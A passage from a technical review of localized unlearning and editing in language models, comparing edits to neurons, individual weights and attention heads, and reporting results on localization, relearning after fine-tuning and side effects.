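For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. However, their appendix describes random parts, random feed-forward layers and unrestricted editing as "competitive" with the lookup layers. The test also worked on only one task. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the answers came back after any edit. When they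 edited whole sports, all of the answers came back, because training on half the basketball players is enough to teach a model what the other half play.

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose sport they hadn't edited, then applied them to athletes whose sport they had. Probes on the early layers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by attribution or tracing, but mostly couldn't after edits to the lookup layers. Part of this difference arises because editing a late layer can't change the activations of earlier ones. In Gemma-2-9B, editing random feed-forward layers again worked about as well as editing the lookup layers.

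The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that causal tracing doesn't help in choosing where to edit, and Guo and colleagues report that edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model. The studies disagree about whether any localization helps. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that early feed-forward layers are a better place to edit than the late parts that attribution patching selects. The relearning results don't show that the exact choice of early layers matters, because random choices did nearly as well.

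### Resetting the critical parts

Fine-tuning against a target can teach the chosen parts to cancel what the rest of the model contributes, so they need not be the parts that hold the knowledge. An edit that erases the chosen parts and never trains against the target can't do this, and the choice of parts should matter more. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, tested such an edit on image classifiers. Their method, Deletion by Example Localization, has three steps:

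1. Score every weight by the size of w × g on the forget set.
2. Score each output channel (an image network's counterpart to a neuron) by the average of its highest-scoring weights.
3. Reset the top channels to untrained values, and fine-tune them on the retain set only.

They used this method to make a classifier forget a tenth of its training images. Resetting 30% of the weights brought its accuracy on those images within half a percentage point of that of a network retrained without them, and lowered its accuracy on new images by about two points. As a control, they reset the same number of channels in each layer, but chose them at random. The channels chosen by score did matter more. With 16% of the weights reset, accuracy on the forgotten images was 2.9 points above the retrained network's when channels were chosen by score, and 8.6 points above it when they were chosen at random.

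When the researchers used the same scores to pick individual weights instead of whole channels, accuracy on new images fell by 11.6 points instead of 4.4. They suggest that scores for single weights are too error-prone, and that grouping the weights reduces the error. But these networks classify images, and the result may not carry over to facts in a language model.

### Planted knowledge

Nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores a fact, so there is no known correct answer to check a localization against. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that using one attribution method's choice as the correct answer would only show how far other methods agree with it. Researchers get around this by planting knowledge in parts of a model they have picked beforehand.

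Lee, Hwang and colleagues did this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) with TOFU's invented authors, using Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained each model on the retain set, then on the forget set. During the second step they let only a random 10% of neuron output vectors change, so whatever the model learned about the forget set had to be in those vectors. They then applied four unlearning methods either to the same 10% or to a different random 10%.

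Knowing the right location didn't help. Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention in two ways for each method and model, and none of the sixteen comparisons showed a significant difference between the true location and the random one. They also trained the chosen vectors to make each feed-forward block produce the same output as in the model that was never trained on the forget set, and the random vectors could do that about as well as the true ones.

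They also tested three published localization methods on models without planted knowledge, again editing 10% of the vectors. Their main score is the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, where higher is better. On OLMo 2, random vectors scored 0.582 and the best localization method 0.542. On Llama, the scores were 0.529 and 0.525, a gap too small to matter.

Boglioni and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They planted the personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, confining each group's details to its own random 5% of the weights. They then scored unlearning methods on whether they changed the right weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set ranks above one from outside it, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit scored 0.500, as did MemFlex, which compares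 gradients on the forget and retain sets. SimNPO, a version of negative preference optimization with no localization step, scored 0.515.

These scores show less than they seem to, because the planted details sit in individual weights scattered at random through the model. Those weights don't line up with any neuron, head or low-rank direction, so a method that edits whole units had almost no chance of matching them.

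Boglioni and colleagues also tested a method that was given the location of the personal details and changed only the weights that held them. It used simple training that raised the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Afterwards, the smaller model reproduced 1.6% of the tokens in the forgotten email addresses, compared with 17.7% after SimNPO and 63.2% after AlphaEdit. In the larger model, the method lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by 28.8. Fine-tuning on other people's details also brought back fewer email addresses than after any other method. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, though, SimNPO resisted that attack equally well.

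Boglioni and colleagues didn't run the comparison needed to show that Lee and colleagues were wrong and that location matters. The forget set occupied three groups' weights, or 15% of those available, and restricting the same training to a random 15% might have protected the rest of the model just as well. But Lee and colleagues didn't test relearning, so the true location might have an advantage that their measures missed. An experiment with both a random control and a relearning test would settle the question.

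### Scoring the edit instead of the storage

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in known places, and their localization score identified those places almost perfectly (0.981, where chance is 0.5). Yet the place where a fact was stored was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts, which is about chance. Editing through a low-rank addition to the weights was better for 35 of the 36. Always using the low-rank addition would therefore have worked far better than editing each fact where it was stored. Hase and colleagues similarly found it better to ignore the tracing scores and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

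Their alternative is to score each part by what the planned edit would do there. For each neuron's output vector, they take the first update that the unlearning method would make and use gradients to estimate its effect on four kinds of text. The score is

(F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

where F is the predicted forgetting, R is the predicted damage to the retain set, P is the damage to other behavior the editor wants to protect, and N is the change on neutral text. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A part scores highly if changing it would remove the target and do little else.

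The best parts to edit depended on the unlearning method. Qian and colleagues picked equal numbers of vectors for negative preference optimization and for SimNPO, a closely related method, and only about a quarter of the picks were the same. They started from this score, sometimes revised the selection during training, and beat ten other ways of choosing vectors in 19 of 20 comparisons on data derived from TOFU, though several of the margins were tiny. With a third unlearning method, some older ways of choosing vectors still did better.

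### Checking a localization before trusting it

These experiments suggest a way for an editor to find out whether a localization is worth using:

1. Fix the unit, the unlearning method and the number of parts first, because a localization that helps one method may not help another.
2. Plant some invented facts in known parts of a copy of the model and see whether the scores find them. If they don't, drop the method. If they do, carry on, since finding the knowledge doesn't guarantee a better edit.
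3. Draw random sets of parts of the same size, with the same number from each layer as the chosen set, and apply the same edit to each. Tune the learning rate separately for the chosen and the random sets. A useless localization will beat five random sets by luck one time in six, and nineteen random sets one time in twenty.
4. Include two simple alternatives: editing the same early feed-forward layers for every target, and editing the whole model.
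5. Compare the edits at equal cost. Lee and colleagues, for example, measured forgetting at the point where each model's general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its original level.
6. Run the tests that the chosen standard of removal requires, including multiple choice and relearning, on the random sets too. If the chosen parts do no better than random ones, pick whichever parts are cheapest to edit.

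## Editing single neurons

An editor scores neurons by how much they matter to the target knowledge and changes only those with the highest scores. In 2024, for example, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the neurons of a language model that were much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. The method needs no learned dictionary and changes the weights directly. How well it can remove one fact without harming others depends on how facts share neurons.

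### Scoring, selecting and changing neurons

Activation is the cheapest score, but it doesn't show what a neuron writes. Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, ran into this problem with image classifiers. Their method weakens the units that respond most to images of the class to be forgotten. Average activation worked as a score in a convolutional network, where the classifier reads those units directly. In a vision transformer it left the class almost intact, because a neuron there reaches the classifier only through its output vector, and a very active neuron may write nothing relevant to the class. Muizz and colleagues switched to

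score = average over the forget set of a(v · u)/s

where a is the neuron's activation, v its output vector, u the direction in the residual stream that raises the class's score, and s the scale set by the final normalization. The edited transformer then ended up 11.5 points from a network retrained without the class, on their measure of distance, compared with 33.7 for a gradient-based rival.

In a language model, u would be the direction that raises the score of the answer's first token. The formula measures only what the neuron adds directly to the output, so it misses early neurons that affect the output through later layers. This is a serious gap because Guo and colleagues got better results from editing early layers.

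Gradient scores include indirect effects. Integrated gradients, a common choice, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient of the answer's score over those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. Averaging allows for effects that aren't proportional to the change, but each step requires another backward pass through the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) got better results from RelP, which uses a single backward pass, than from integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP holds the attention patterns and normalization scales at their current values while computing the gradient.

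The editor then needs a cutoff. A threshold on the score is risky when the forget set is small. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens every weight whose importance to the forget set is high relative to its importance to all the training data, with no limit on how many weights it changes. Given five images of the class to be forgotten, it left a small image classifier 90 points from the retrained network. When Muizz and colleagues instead selected a fixed fraction of the units, taking the highest-ranked ones, the gap was 0.2 points. But a fixed fraction selects the same number of units regardless of how many the target depends on.

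There are several ways to change the chosen neurons:

- Zeroing a neuron's output vector deletes its contribution to every text.
- Replacing its activation with the average deletes only the variation. The editor zeroes the output vector and adds the neuron's average contribution to the block as a constant. This keeps later layers closer to the inputs they are used to.
- Scaling weakens the neuron. Muizz and colleagues multiply its input and output weights by a factor below one, score all the units again, and repeat for up to 20 rounds. A weakened unit scores lower, so later rounds mostly pick new ones.
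- Rewriting gives the neuron a different output vector, or different input weights so that it fires on different text.

In models where activations can also be strongly negative, positive and negative activations of the same neuron can have different functions. Editing the neuron's output vector affects both, so an editor who has checked only the texts on which the neuron is strongly positive may unknowingly remove the function of its negative activations.

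### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues made this kind of editing well known in 2022 with *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They used integrated gradients to score neurons in BERT on several differently worded prompts for each fact, and kept only the neurons that scored highly across many of the wordings. Setting these neurons to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. To change a fact, they subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and added the new answer's.

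Niu and colleagues objected in 2024 that the procedure isn't specific to knowledge. They also used it to find and edit neurons for grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun. In their view, feed-forward weights store patterns about which words go together, and editing the weights changes those patterns more than it changes facts. If so, an edit could succeed on the original prompt but fail Cohen and colleagues' tests of its logical consequences.

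### Can people read neurons?

If people could tell what each neuron does, an editor could check the top-scoring neurons and exclude from the edit any that also do unrelated work. By 2023 many interpretability researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons and turned to dictionary features, but several groups have since returned to neurons.

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are". They took m to be the gap between the scores of the right and wrong forms, and measured a set of neurons C by its faithfulness:

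faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing intact)

Neurons that aren't intact stay at their average activations. Completeness uses the same formula with everything except C intact, so a perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A set of about 200 neurons came close to both values, roughly matching sets of SAE features. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output instead of the activations of its hidden units. Sets built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger.

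Completeness is a deletion test, but it does not establish that deleting 200 neurons from the model would remove verb agreement. The researchers counted a neuron at each token position separately and changed it only at the chosen positions, whereas a weight edit changes it everywhere.

Two publications from the interpretability company Goodfire go further. Cammarata estimated in October 2026 that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

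Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a deleted neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description reversed 73% of the damage that the researchers considered recoverable. Both results are strongest for high activations, but deleting a neuron also removes its weak activations, which the descriptions cover less well.

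Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs rather than by the text that activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

*NeuronScope* (2026), by contrast, assumes that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, and uses a system of AI agents to explain each pattern separately. In three open models, these explanations predicted activations better than a single description per neuron did.

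inneratom-ai challenged the claim that models use few neurons at a time. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons on each token, zeroed the others, and found that the model's loss rose by 2.9%. But they left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai reports, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons.

inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the other families, the number rose between 1.4-fold and 6.1-fold.

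These findings are compatible with the claim that most neurons serve one purpose, because a model could use 286,000 single-purpose neurons on every token. inneratom-ai says it hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure. The rising number of neurons used makes it harder for a person to trace everything that contributes to an answer.

For editing, the share of neurons kept is more informative. The largest Gemma 3 model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, so its average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens, and deleting that neuron would change something on about a fifth of all tokens. The change may often be slight, since the test selects neurons by how strongly they fire and not by their effect on the answer. Some neurons also fire far more often than others. Still, if the average neuron is used that often, few can be reserved for a single fact.

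### Why a readable neuron can still be shared

The neuron that writes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author is easy to interpret. It adds one concept, so it counts as clean by Shone and Dunlap's measure. An editor who knows what a neuron does knows what deleting it will remove, but many facts may rely on what it does.

Arora and colleagues give a fuller example. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups:

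| Group | What else an editor might damage by deleting it |
|---|---|
| Capital | Questions about other capitals |
| State | Questions about other states |
| Dallas | Other facts about Dallas and nearby cities |
| Texas | Other facts about Texas |
| Say a capital | Naming the capital of any state |
| Say Austin | Other answers that mention Austin |

The second column is inferred from the groups' roles, but the researchers tested some of it. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This neuron is readable and has a large effect, but it is a poor target for removing only the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, because that fact depends on a combination of neurons, each of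 which also takes part in other combinations.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. The upper figure is only about 0.06% of the roughly 460,000 neurons in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

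Small sets can still overlap a great deal. Suppose a model knows a million facts and each depends on 100 of its 460,000 neurons. The average neuron then takes part in

1,000,000 × 100 / 460,000 ≈ 217 facts,

and deleting the 100 neurons behind one fact affects about 21,600 others. If facts shared neurons at random, nearly all of those would lose just one neuron in a hundred, and most would probably survive. But Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Two facts about the same novelist could therefore share dozens of neurons, while a fact about chemistry might share none with either. A test like MMLU would hardly register the damage, because it would fall mainly on close neighbours of the target.

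According to Cammarata, a neuron that first responds to one thing comes to respond to related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so deleting it to remove knowledge of the shipwreck would also remove a little of what the model knows about those subjects. Some neurons also respond to unrelated things, though apparently less often. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

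A neuron edit may also leave enough related knowledge for the model to produce a plausible wrong answer. According to 新智元, when Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Borges is also a Latin American author, so he fits the knowledge that remained. That edit meets the output standard for this question. If the aim was to remove the novel altogether, the edit would not meet the never-trained standard, because a model whose training data never mentioned the book would have no basis for favouring Latin American authors.

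### Editing single weights instead

Editing individual weights within a neuron might separate facts that share that neuron. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has more than 12,000 weights. In principle, an editor could remove the input weights that let text about passwords activate the "John" neuron and keep those that let text about the Gospels activate it.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of edit in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, while looking for methods that resist relearning. They tried to make Pythia-14M, a tiny language model, forget how to write Python while keeping its ability to predict Wikipedia text. For each method, they ran an automated search for settings that kept the loss on Python high even when unlearning was followed by a fixed amount of fine-tuning on Python. They rejected trials that did too much damage to the model's performance on Wikipedia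 text.

In the neuron edit, they deleted the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on the retain set. In the weight edit, they scored each weight by multiplying the activation going into it by the activation coming out, then deleted the highest-scoring weights. They describe deleting weights as "dramatically better" in their appendix on failed methods, but give no numbers for the comparison. They conclude that neurons are not granular enough.

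The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the two edits used different scores as well as different units. Muizz and colleagues had little success in a transformer when they chose neurons by activation alone, so a poor score could explain part of the gap. Pythia-14M also has only about 3,000 neurons, so it has much less room for specialized ones than a model with hundreds of thousands. And when Torkzadehmahani and colleagues edited image classifiers, single weights worked less well than whole channels, so smaller units don't always allow more precise edits.

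Sondej and colleagues got even better results using gradients. Their final method changes a weight only when the same change would raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. About half of the weights meet that condition at any step. When the researchers tried to narrow the edit to the most promising weights, the best setting still changed around half of them. The edits that best resisted relearning in this small model therefore changed many weights.

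The researchers got the best results in all three models they tested by training the input weights, which determine whether neurons fire. Training the output weights damaged general performance so much that they advise against it. This is evidence against the usual practice of zeroing output vectors, although zeroing may not do the same damage as gradual training.

### Relearning after neurons are gone

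A little calculus shows why zeroing the output vector gives weak protection against fine-tuning. Take a simple neuron with input weights w, output vector v and activation a = σ(w · x), where x is the normalized stream. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to whatever the neuron adds to the stream, then

gradient for v = a × g

gradient for w = σ′(w · x) × (v · g) × x.

If the editor sets only v to zero, the neuron still fires on the target text, so a isn't zero and the first step of fine-tuning starts to rebuild v. If the editor also sets w and any bias to zero, a is zero for the usual choices of σ. The gradients for v and w are then zero too, and ordinary fine-tuning cannot restore the neuron. An editor who wants to delete a neuron permanently should therefore zero all three.

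Sondej and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their success with input weights. Once a neuron stops firing, backpropagation can no longer update the weights on either side of it.

Permanently removing a neuron doesn't stop the model from learning the same thing elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez pruned the neurons that represented a concept and then retrained the model. It quickly relearned the concept, using other neurons with similar meanings. The remaining neurons gave the model a head start, as one would expect if related neurons share parts of a concept.

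Simple deletion has also done poorly in later tests. Sondej and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments, including the neuron and weight deletions described above. Almost all their methods raised the loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning typically brought it straight back down. Most of these trials used tiny models. Some of the recovery may also have been new learning, because fine-tuning on Python also teaches Python.

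Muizz and colleagues found, without any fine-tuning, that information about a forgotten class survived their edit to an image classifier. The edited classifier never chose that class, but the activations just before its final layer still distinguished it from the others. The same was true of the rival methods they tested. Blocking the class's output score brought the network as close to a retrained one as any of the edits did. Those results concern image classes, but Shone and Dunlap report that most of the unlearning methods they tested on language models also appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

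## Editing attention heads

Attention heads mostly retrieve facts that other parts of the model store. Editing a head therefore tends to block one way of retrieving a fact without removing the fact from the feed-forward weights. Heads are better targets when the goal is to change which source a model answers from, what it copies or how it writes.

### What heads do when a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 and GPT-J look up and extract facts, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward layers first look up information about the subject ("Beats Music"). Attention then carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt. Finally, heads at that token attend to the subject and extract the requested attribute, here "Apple".

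"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested the lookup stage by measuring what share of the 50 tokens most favored by the subject's representation appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early feed-forward updates in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates cut it by less than 30%. To test the extraction stage, the paper blocked the last token from attending to the subject in a group of neighbouring layers, which lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. The heads also do more than pass the answer along, since just before extraction it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's representation favored.

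Some attention heads store facts as well as extract them. When attention extracted the answer, at least one head's own weights mapped the subject to that answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most mappings held hundreds each. Deleting one of those heads would remove some stored knowledge, but it would affect hundreds of facts at once.

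*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that several kinds of head contribute to one answer. Some attend to the subject and extract its attributes, including ones irrelevant to the prompt. Others attend to the relation and promote possible answers without favoring the correct one. The correct answer scores highest because these contributions add up, so there may be no single head whose deletion would remove the fact.

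### Scoring heads and changing their strength

An editor can delete each head in turn and measure how far the answer's probability falls. As with neurons, the editor can use less compute by scoring each head with the dot product of its output and the answer's vector in the unembedding matrix.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, score heads without running the model at all. For each head they compute

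M = E W_V W_O U,

where E holds the token embeddings and U is the unembedding matrix. The entry of M for a pair of tokens estimates how strongly the head promotes the second token when it attends to the first. A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs, such as (France, Paris), in which the second token is among the highest entries in the first token's row. This works less well in early layers, where heads may write information that doesn't correspond to any output token.

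The edit itself multiplies the head's output by a number s. Setting s to 0 deletes the head, a value above 1 amplifies it, and a negative value makes it push against whatever it used to promote. If a head contributes c to one answer's lead over another, then, ignoring later layers,

new lead = old lead + (s − 1)c.

Suppose the memorized answer leads by 2 and the head contributes 3 to that lead. Deleting the head puts the answer behind by 1, and setting s to −1 puts it behind by 4, so flipping a head's sign is a stronger change than deleting it. Multiplying the head's part of W_O by s makes the edit permanent.

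Elhelo and Geva tested their scores by deleting heads from Pythia 12B. Deleting the heads for mapping countries to capitals cut accuracy on that task from 97% to 0%, while accuracy on control tasks went from 89% to 90%. Deleting the same number of random heads left accuracy on the capitals task at 95%. But they deleted up to 150 heads per relation and chose control tasks that shared fewer than 15% of the deleted heads, so the controls are weak evidence about tasks that share more. Even with control tasks chosen this way, deleting the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives lowered accuracy on the control tasks for that relation from 92% to 63%.

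This edit removes a whole relation. Using it to remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland would also remove the model's knowledge of every other country's capital.

### Choosing between memory and the prompt

Some attention heads affect whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. They scored each head by how much it promoted the memorized city over the one in the prompt, and used 200 examples to tune how much to scale the heads.

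In Pythia-1.4b, multiplying the output of one of the 384 attention heads by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% across 62,992 prompts. The share that gave the memorized capital fell from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head raised the share of memorized answers only to 50%, perhaps because the feed-forward layers also have to supply the fact.

Yu and colleagues found that this head mainly promotes geographical words. When they applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, memorized and prompted answers both became less common and invalid answers became more common, so the head evidently isn't a general switch between memory and prompt. Because every prompt in the main experiment included a competing city, that experiment doesn't show that the model had lost the real capitals.

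A head's role can also change with the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2b prompts containing one false sentence and identified the four heads whose deletion most increased the probability of the false answer given in the prompt. When they replaced the sentence with a persuasive false paragraph, deleting two of those heads instead made the false answer less likely and the memorized answer more likely.

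Deleting more heads does not always work better. With false paragraphs, deleting the single head whose deletion best restored memorized answers raised the probability of those answers from 0.03 to 0.12, and deleting the best three raised it to 0.24. Deleting the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten deletions helped on its own. Deleting an early head changes the input to later heads, so a score computed on the intact model may no longer apply.

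Their method, JuICE, avoids this by running the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few chosen heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs back in. The table gives Gemma-2b's average accuracy on six kinds of facts, where the right answer is the memorized one.

| Method | No false context | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
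| Pruning heads, chosen with 200 examples | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Scaling heads in a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Pruning lowered scores on ordinary questions by 17 points, while JuICE didn't lower them at all. Heads that Li and colleagues chose using only four questions about capitals also helped on questions about athletes, authors and companies. But JuICE depends on outputs saved from an unmodified run, so rescaling weights can't make its effect permanent.

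### Groups of heads for a concept

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, look for heads that promote a particular concept. They represent the concept as a vector, such as a direction from a sparse autoencoder, and pick the heads whose outputs align most closely with it. In Gemma-2-2B-it, five of the 208 heads stood out for each of four concepts.

Flipping the sign of the five attention heads for "French" cut the share of French replies to French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%. Subtracting the dictionary feature directly cut it to 3.98% at best. The edited model replied in English instead, so this edit changed the language of the answer but not necessarily what the model knew.

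Edits aimed at knowledge had odder results. After Su and colleagues flipped the "San Francisco" heads and asked for five cities in California, the model listed Los Angeles, New York, London, Chicago and San Antonio. With the "dog" heads flipped, it named the hummingbird as the animal best known for barking. A lack of training data about San Francisco would not explain why a model places London in California, so the first edit fails the never-trained standard and also damages neighbouring knowledge.

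Su and colleagues give only example outputs for those two edits, but they measured side effects when they amplified five "reasoning" heads in Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 1.4. Accuracy on grade-school math rose from 84.6% to 85.4%, and scores on common sense and coding changed by less than two points. Gently amplifying heads may do much less damage than flipping them, so these scores don't show that the deletions were safe.

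In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) start from a list of words for the concept. They measure how much of the variation in each head's output they can rebuild from those words' unembedding vectors, then flip the heads where that share is highest. In Mistral-7B, flipping eight heads (0.8% of the total) noticeably hurt performance on trivia questions whose answer was a country, and hurt performance on other questions less. Flipping heads chosen by the simpler dot-product score hurt both equally.

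They also flipped heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which writes captions for images. The table gives each result as a percentage of the unedited model's result. Caption quality means similarity to captions written by people.

| Words to suppress | Heads flipped | Words remaining | Words remaining, random heads | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 16 | 18% | 115% | 91% |
| Sentiments | 8 | 10% | 110% | 99% |
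| Quantities | 16 | 10% | 103% | 83% |

In one example, the edit changed "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to a dachshund "wearing a sweater". Word counts show what the model mentions, but not whether it could still answer a direct question about the sweater's color. These are good results for a style edit, but weak evidence that the edit removed any knowledge.

The method also made Mistral-7B produce toxic replies less often. On one set of prompts, flipping 32 heads roughly halved the number of toxic replies, while flipping random heads reduced it by 5%.

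Related concepts share heads, as related facts share neurons. Basile and colleagues found that flipping heads chosen for their role in reading handwritten digits also damaged recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Flipping many heads can do damage even when they are chosen at random. In Gemma3-12B, flipping 32 random heads cut accuracy on traffic signs to 41% of normal.

### Using heads to guide unlearning

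Heads can also help an unlearning method that makes its main change elsewhere. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, presented such a method, ALMPU, at the AAAI conference in 2026. It has three steps:

1. Freeze the model, attach a trainable multiplier to each dimension of each head's output, and train the multipliers to predict the forget set better. A penalty keeps most of them close to 1.
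2. Select the heads whose multipliers moved furthest from 1.
3. Alternate between two kinds of training. One changes the model's weights with RMU's loss, which pushes a layer's activations on the forget set toward a random vector. The other holds the weights fixed and trains a vector added to each selected head's output, so that the model's answers on the forget set match the original model's again.

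The added vectors simulate an attacker trying to restore the knowledge. They are meant to make RMU find changes that still work under such an attack.

Tian and Zhou edited Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned it on small numbers of examples from the forget set. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gets 25% and the unedited model gets 64.6%.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
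|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.1% | 48.4% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Negative preference optimization | 30.0% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| ALMPU | 29.9% | 33.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% |

ALMPU slowed relearning considerably but didn't prevent it. After 50 examples, about four fifths of the lost accuracy had returned. When Tian and Zhou fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text instead, RMU resisted relearning just as well as ALMPU.

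The choice of heads mattered less than the method's design suggests. Adding vectors to every head in the layer gave 56.9% accuracy after fine-tuning on 50 examples, slightly better than the 57.8% with selected heads (lower is better). Selection mainly helped before fine-tuning, when accuracy was 29.9% with selected heads and 36.1% with all of them. Random subsets did worse than the selected heads at every stage. Tian and Zhou report no general-ability score such as MMLU, so the effect on the rest of the model is unknown.

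### When heads are the right unit

Editing heads is best suited to behaviors that depend on moving information. Elhelo and Geva report that deleting the heads that copy names cut Pythia 12B's accuracy at copying names from 100% to 24% without harming the control tasks. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that the critical heads in instruction following select and route information rather than store it. Heads are also a reasonable choice for changing the language of a reply, or for making the model favor the prompt over its memory in one well-tested type of question. When a model has memorized two conflicting versions of a fact, the heads that matter most are mainly in the last layers, according to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026).

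Attention heads are usually the wrong part to edit when removing a stored fact. Deleting a head is too coarse to target a single fact, and other heads can still extract the answer from the subject's representation. Guo and colleagues' results on editing lookup layers also support this conclusion.

It is also difficult to add a new fact by editing a head. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that amplifying something a head already does had the intended effect in 88 to 91% of trials, but that installing new behavior was harder. A head averages over the positions it attends to, which dilutes the new information unless the editor also changes the head's attention pattern. An editor can make a narrower change by removing only one direction from a head's input, as *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) did with three heads.

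Evidence on relearning is missing for nearly all of these edits. Yu, Su, Basile, Elhelo and their colleagues measured what models did right after scaling or deleting heads, and report no test of whether fine-tuning reverses the effect. ALMPU's results can't show whether edits to heads resist relearning, because its unlearning comes from RMU's changes to the weights.

Edits to attention heads may be easy to undo. Flipping a head's sign destroys no information, so multiplying by −1 again restores the model exactly. As with neurons, fine-tuning can rebuild output weights (here W_O) that an editor has zeroed, unless the editor also zeroes W_V and any biases. But in models such as Llama 3.1, several heads share one W_V, so zeroing it would disable the whole group. Even if a head were permanently disabled, the fact would remain in the subject's representation, and fine-tuning might only need to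 teach another head to retrieve it.

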